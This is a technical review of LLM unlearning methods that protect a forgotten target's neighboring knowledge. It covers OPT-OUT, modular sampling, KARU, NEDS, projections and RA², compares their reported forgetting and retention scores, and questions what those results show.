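Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, made models forget everything about a famous person, such as Cristiano Ronaldo, while training them on people connected to that person. For each of 20 targets, they found people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it, then chose the ten most viewed over three years. Some people were neighbors of several targets, so the final set has 144 people. GPT-4o wrote an average of about 647 questions and answers per person. Choi and colleagues compare these neighbors to hard negatives, which are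 examples so close to the target that the model has to learn what separates them.

Their training minimizes

$$L_{\text{NPO}} + L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\, SW(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The retain loss covers the neighbors and a large set of general instructions. The last term is a sliced Wasserstein distance, which estimates the least total movement needed to turn the original parameter values into the current ones.

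The distance term mainly improved forgetting. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding it to NPO with the same retained data raised forget quality from 82.6 to 87.8 out of 100 and left retain quality at 46.6. The original model's retain quality was 51.2. In a separate comparison averaged over five methods, training on the general instructions alone, without the neighbor data, gave about the same forgetting but much lower retain quality.

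Retain quality combines scores on neighbors and general instructions. On the neighbors alone, word overlap with the correct answers hardly changed (61.4% to 62.0%), but a score for how strongly the model prefers correct answers to false ones fell from 50.7 to 40.0.

Later studies support using close examples, though the benefit can be small. When *From Anchors to Supervision* replaced its neighbor examples with general Wikipedia text, the average neighbor score fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with GradDiff and from 0.616 to 0.603 with a KL penalty. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compared retained examples close to the forget set with examples typical of the retained data as a whole, and the close ones gave the best word overlap on retained questions.

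But links may not be the best way to find close examples. Chang and Lee found that questions sharing the forget set's wording gave better protection overall than questions about linked people. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* also objects to requiring links in both directions. The page on the historian Benedetto Varchi links to Florence, his birthplace, but the page on Florence doesn't link back. Choi and colleagues' rule would exclude Florence anyway, because it only accepts people.

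### Mixing neighbors and pairing them with targets

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* tests whether retaining several types of neighbor works better than retaining one. Its 20 targets are people with little-read Wikipedia pages. Direct neighbors are subjects linked from the target's page, such as Paris for Adrienne Monnier, who lived there. Indirect neighbors are people in the same profession. Every retain set also contains general questions. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the data, including the test questions, so that it would know the answers.

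They also varied how training combines the 98 forget questions with the 1,801 retained ones. In 1:1 sampling, each pass through the forget questions uses only 98 retained questions. Cyclic sampling goes through all the retained questions, repeating the forget questions as needed. Modular sampling does the same, but it pairs each question about a neighbor with a forget question about that neighbor's target, and each general question with a random forget question. For example, it might pair a question about Monnier with one about Paris, but never with one about Florence.

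The table lists a forgetting score followed by a retention score, both from 0 to 1, with higher values better. The original model scored 0.30 on forgetting and 0.73 on retention.

| Retained neighbors and sampling | GradDiff | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, cyclic | 0.96, 0.34 | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.57, 0.76 |
| Indirect, cyclic | 0.89, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.77 |
| Equal numbers of both, cyclic | 0.97, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.57, 0.79 |
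| All, 1:1 at random | 0.35, 0.73 | 0.35, 0.72 | 0.36, 0.71 |
| All, cyclic | 0.97, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.78 | 0.70, 0.80 |
| All, modular | 0.89, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.79 | 0.82, 0.79 |

The paper recommends mixing neighbor types, but an equal mix retained more than either type alone only under DPO. Using all the neighbors worked better, with retention at least as good as with either type alone under every method. That retain set was also the largest, so the benefit may come from its size rather than its variety.

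The paper also concludes that 1:1 sampling is ineffective, but the amount of training explains most of the difference between it and the other sampling methods. In four passes, 1:1 sampling used each forget question four times, while cyclic sampling used it about 74 times. When the researchers ran 1:1 sampling with DPO for 100 passes, the scores were 0.79 and 0.78, close to those of modular sampling.

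Cyclic and modular sampling are easier to compare because they involve the same amount of training. Under DPO, modular sampling raised forgetting from 0.70 to 0.82 with almost no loss of retention. Under GradDiff, modular sampling retained more but forgot less, and under NPO the differences were at most 0.02. The researchers suggest that related pairs give steadier gradients, but they didn't measure this.

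### Training more often on the closest examples

KARU, the method in *What Should LLMs Forget*, changes how often training uses each retained example. It builds on the reinforcement learning method in *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which first trains a model to refuse questions about the target. This makes the model refuse similar questions too. To correct this, GPT-4o mini replaces the target's name in the forget questions, for example changing Stephen King to J. K. Rowling. Further training then rewards the model for refusing the original questions and for answering the new ones much as it did before unlearning. The new questions keep the form of the forget questions, so they resemble Chang and Lee's syntactic retain sets.

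KARU makes three changes to RULE. It applies rewards to the individual tokens that state a fact, it makes the model's predictions at those tokens less certain, and it uses adaptive neighborhood sampling to favor retained examples near the forget set. The sampling has three steps:

1. Run the forget and retained examples through the model after refusal training, and record a representation $h$ for each.
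2. Measure how far each retained example is from the forget set.
3. Rank the retained examples by distance and give the closest ones more weight.

The distance in step 2 is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d = \sqrt{(h-\mu_f)^\top \Sigma_f^{-1} (h-\mu_f)}$$

where $\mu_f$ is the average representation of the forget set and $\Sigma_f$ describes how the forget examples vary around it. Differences count for less in directions where the forget examples already vary widely. An example's weight in step 3 is

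$$w = 1 + \beta \max\!\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha n}\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of retained examples, $\alpha$ is the share that gets extra weight and $\beta$ sets how much. Suppose there are 1,000 retained examples, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 3$. The closest example then has a weight of 3.97, the 50th has 2.5, and all those from the 100th onward have 1. The nearest tenth of the examples makes up about 22% of the training draws instead of 10%.

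The weighting is based on the paper's finding that retained examples closer to the forget set are damaged more. The researchers chose Mahalanobis distance because it separated forget examples from retained ones better than Euclidean or cosine distance did. They didn't compare how well the three distances predict damage, which matters more for the weighting.

They then added the changes one at a time on RWKU, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives the score on questions about the target (lower is better), then the score on neighbors.

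| Version | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9, 87.6 | 76.9, 87.6 |
| RULE | 30.3, 61.4 | 32.5, 71.9 |
| With token rewards | 27.7, 63.9 | 25.6, 70.4 |
| With less certain predictions as well | 24.0, 61.6 | 22.1, 65.3 |
| With neighborhood sampling as well | 23.7, 67.7 | 22.6, 71.1 |

Neighborhood sampling raised the neighbor score by 6.1 points under PPO and 5.8 under GRPO, while overall forgetting hardly changed. These gains recovered about a quarter of what the neighbors had lost. But the sampling also made the model reveal more when asked adversarial questions designed to elicit the forgotten answer. Its score on these questions rose from 26.8 to 32.5 under PPO and from 31.5 to 34.0 under GRPO.

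The complete method had lower neighbor scores than RULE on the other two models, by about three points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.4 and 3.0 points on Llama-3.2-3B. It also forgot more in every case, and the ablation covers only the main model, so these results don't show whether neighborhood sampling helped.

*GUARD* (2025) instead scores each forget example by the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient of the retain set, which estimates how much forgetting that example would harm retained knowledge. Using these scores with NPO raised the retained-knowledge score from 37.2 to 50.0. However, a measure of privacy leakage that should lie between −5 and 5 moved further out of range, from 93.0 to 98.2.

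### Anchors from a knowledge graph

*GONE*, from March 2026, introduces a benchmark of facts from knowledge graphs and an unlearning method called NEDS. To protect a target's surroundings, NEDS collects facts close to it in the graph and keeps the ten most similar in meaning. It turns these into questions about neighboring entities, which serve as anchors. Training then minimizes

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\text{target}) + \lambda \sum_{n} w_n\,\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_n|x_n)\big]$$

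where $x_n$ and $y_n$ are an anchor's question and answer. The gradient of the second term, the anchor gradient, counteracts changes that would make the anchor answers less likely.

The paper describes a constraint in NEDS that keeps the probability of each neighbor's answer almost unchanged, but training only adds a penalty for low probability, which can't guarantee this. The penalty is a weighted version of the ordinary retain loss, so NEDS differs from NPO with a retain set mainly in its choice of retained facts.

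The benchmark measures retention, which it calls locality, by word overlap on other facts about the same subject. The answers must be more than three links away from the forgotten answer. For example, a model that has to forget Einstein's Nobel Prize should keep his connection to Germany. In the table, higher is better in every column, and the first three columns measure forgetting.

| Model and method | Direct | Reverse | Multi-hop | Locality |
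|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

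On Llama, NEDS produced much more forgetting than NPO but less retention. On Mistral, the two methods produced about the same forgetting on direct and multi-hop questions, and NEDS scored 12 points higher on locality. But gradient ascent, which trains on no retained facts, scored almost the same as NEDS on locality and 18 points above the original model. Locality must therefore partly reflect something other than preserved knowledge, such as how closely the answers match the expected format.

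An ablation suggests that the choice of anchors may not matter for these questions. Replacing 80% of the anchors with random, distant entities raised locality from 0.882 to 0.894. However, the direct forgetting score in that experiment was only 0.062 with the proper anchors, lower than the original model's score in the main results. If both scores use the same measure, the model had forgotten almost nothing, so there was little damage for the anchors to prevent.

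The researchers also sorted the retained questions by how similar their representations were to those of the target questions. After NEDS, Llama gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.85 in the least similar quarter and 0.75 in the most similar quarter. This difference fits the finding that damage is worse for similar knowledge, but the paper doesn't give each quarter's probability before unlearning, so the more similar facts may have started lower.

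*GONE* acknowledges that NEDS puts erasing the target ahead of preserving neighbors when the two are not well separated in the graph. On RWKU, where neighbors are often closely connected to the target, NEDS lowered the target score from 79.6 to 50.9 and the neighbor score from 90.7 to 57.7. Both drops were the largest of any LoRA method in the comparison. The paper attributes the damage to neighbors to entanglement. A simpler explanation is that the retain set for this experiment came entirely from tests of general ability, so NEDS had no graph neighbors to use as anchors.

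### Projecting the update and redirecting representations

A stricter way to constrain the update is to remove the part that would affect retained examples. As *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* explains, an update at right angles to all the retained gradients leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. Write $g_f^{\perp}$ and $g_q^{\perp}$ for the parts of the forget gradient and a neighbor's gradient that lie outside the span of the retained gradients. A projected step of size $\eta$ changes the neighbor's loss by about

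$$\eta\; g_q^{\perp} \cdot g_f^{\perp}$$

The projected update has no first-order effect on any example in the retain set, but it may still affect other neighbors. For example, suppose the only retained gradient is $(1, 0, 0)$, the forget gradient is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.7)$ and an unseen neighbor's gradient is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Projection reduces the effect on the retained example from 0.5 to 0, but it reduces the effect on the neighbor only from 0.7 to 0.4, because it removes only the part of the update that affects the retained example.

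*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses a projection to restrict the unlearning update. On TOFU, removing the projection substantially lowered retention and also made forgetting worse. Protection was weaker when the retain set contained very few examples, though a moderately sized set seemed to be enough. CIR and RepSelect also restrict the update, by removing or shrinking what different texts have in common.

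RMU's random direction can leave the representations of forget texts unlike anything the later layers normally process. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead moves them toward the nearest representations of retained text. It keeps a collection of representative vectors from the retain set, finds the closest ones for each token of a forget text, and trains the model to move that token's representation toward them. A second loss keeps the representations of retained text in a higher layer close to those in the original model.

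Ling and colleagues took models that had been made to forget hazardous science and tested them on ordinary MMLU questions, each placed after a question about the forgotten subject. RA² scored 43.0% and RMU 29.4%, although the researchers had matched how much the two models forgot, and both scored about the same on MMLU questions alone (56.6% and 56.4%). In one example, both models could answer a question asking which pigment makes plants green. When the researchers put a passage mentioning biosecurity before the question, RA² still answered "chlorophyll", but RMU produced gibberish. These results show that RA² is less sensitive to mentions of the target, but they provide little evidence about the target's closest neighbors because MMLU covers general subjects.

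### Whether protection reaches neighbors left out of training

Choi and colleagues used different questions for training and testing, but both sets covered the same 144 neighbors. The stable word overlap therefore shows that protection can extend to new questions about a protected person. It doesn't show what happens to a linked person whom training never mentioned.

RULE is a stronger test because its retained questions are made by swapping names, while RWKU's neighbor questions cover subjects linked to the target. *What Should LLMs Forget* reports that the better of RULE's two versions scored 32.5 on the target and 71.9 on neighbors. NPO without any retained data scored 31.5 and 72.1. Training on the name-swapped questions gave no visible advantage on RWKU's neighbor questions, even though Zhang and colleagues designed the name-swapped questions to mark the boundary of what the model should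 refuse.

The clearest comparison of neighbors seen in training with unseen ones comes from image classifiers. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports accuracy on retained images closely related to the forgotten ones, for both training images and new ones. Each table cell gives the percent accuracy of a retrained classifier, then that of the paper's unlearning method.

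| Images | Related, in training | Related, unseen | Other, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0, 98.2 | 83.9, 78.2 | 83.4, 81.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.5, 99.0 | 95.7, 91.3 | 90.6, 88.9 |

On CIFAR-100, the unlearned classifier's accuracy was 1.8 points below the retrained classifier's on the related images it had trained on and 5.7 points below on unseen ones. On TinyImageNet, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. The CIFAR-100 result is less certain because the retrained classifier's accuracy on the unseen related images varied by about four points between runs. Local Teacher Distillation showed the same pattern with couches. Protection in these classifiers therefore extends only partly beyond the training examples, as Dolgova and Stich's theory predicts.

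For language models, Peleg and colleagues left tiers 11 to 15 out of training to test whether protecting closer topics also protects more distant ones, but damage is usually smallest that far from the target anyway. Protection seems to extend less well from distant topics to closer ones. When the retain set covered only tiers 1 to 5, even JensUn++ answered none of the tier 0 questions correctly.

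The results don't support a ranking of the methods. Choi and colleagues tested famous people and combined neighbor scores with scores on general instructions, while *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* used obscure people and a model newly trained on the test answers. The KARU and NEDS tests are the most similar, since both use RWKU and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the original model's neighbor score was 87.6 in one paper and 90.7 in the other, KARU removed far more of the target knowledge, and NEDS had no neighbors in its retain set.

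*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* already has data that would help answer the question for language models. The researchers used a language model to list six people in the same profession as each target, then trained on five of them. Questions about the sixth make up about 265 of the 738 test questions, but the paper reports only a combined score that also includes general questions and new questions about the trained neighbors.
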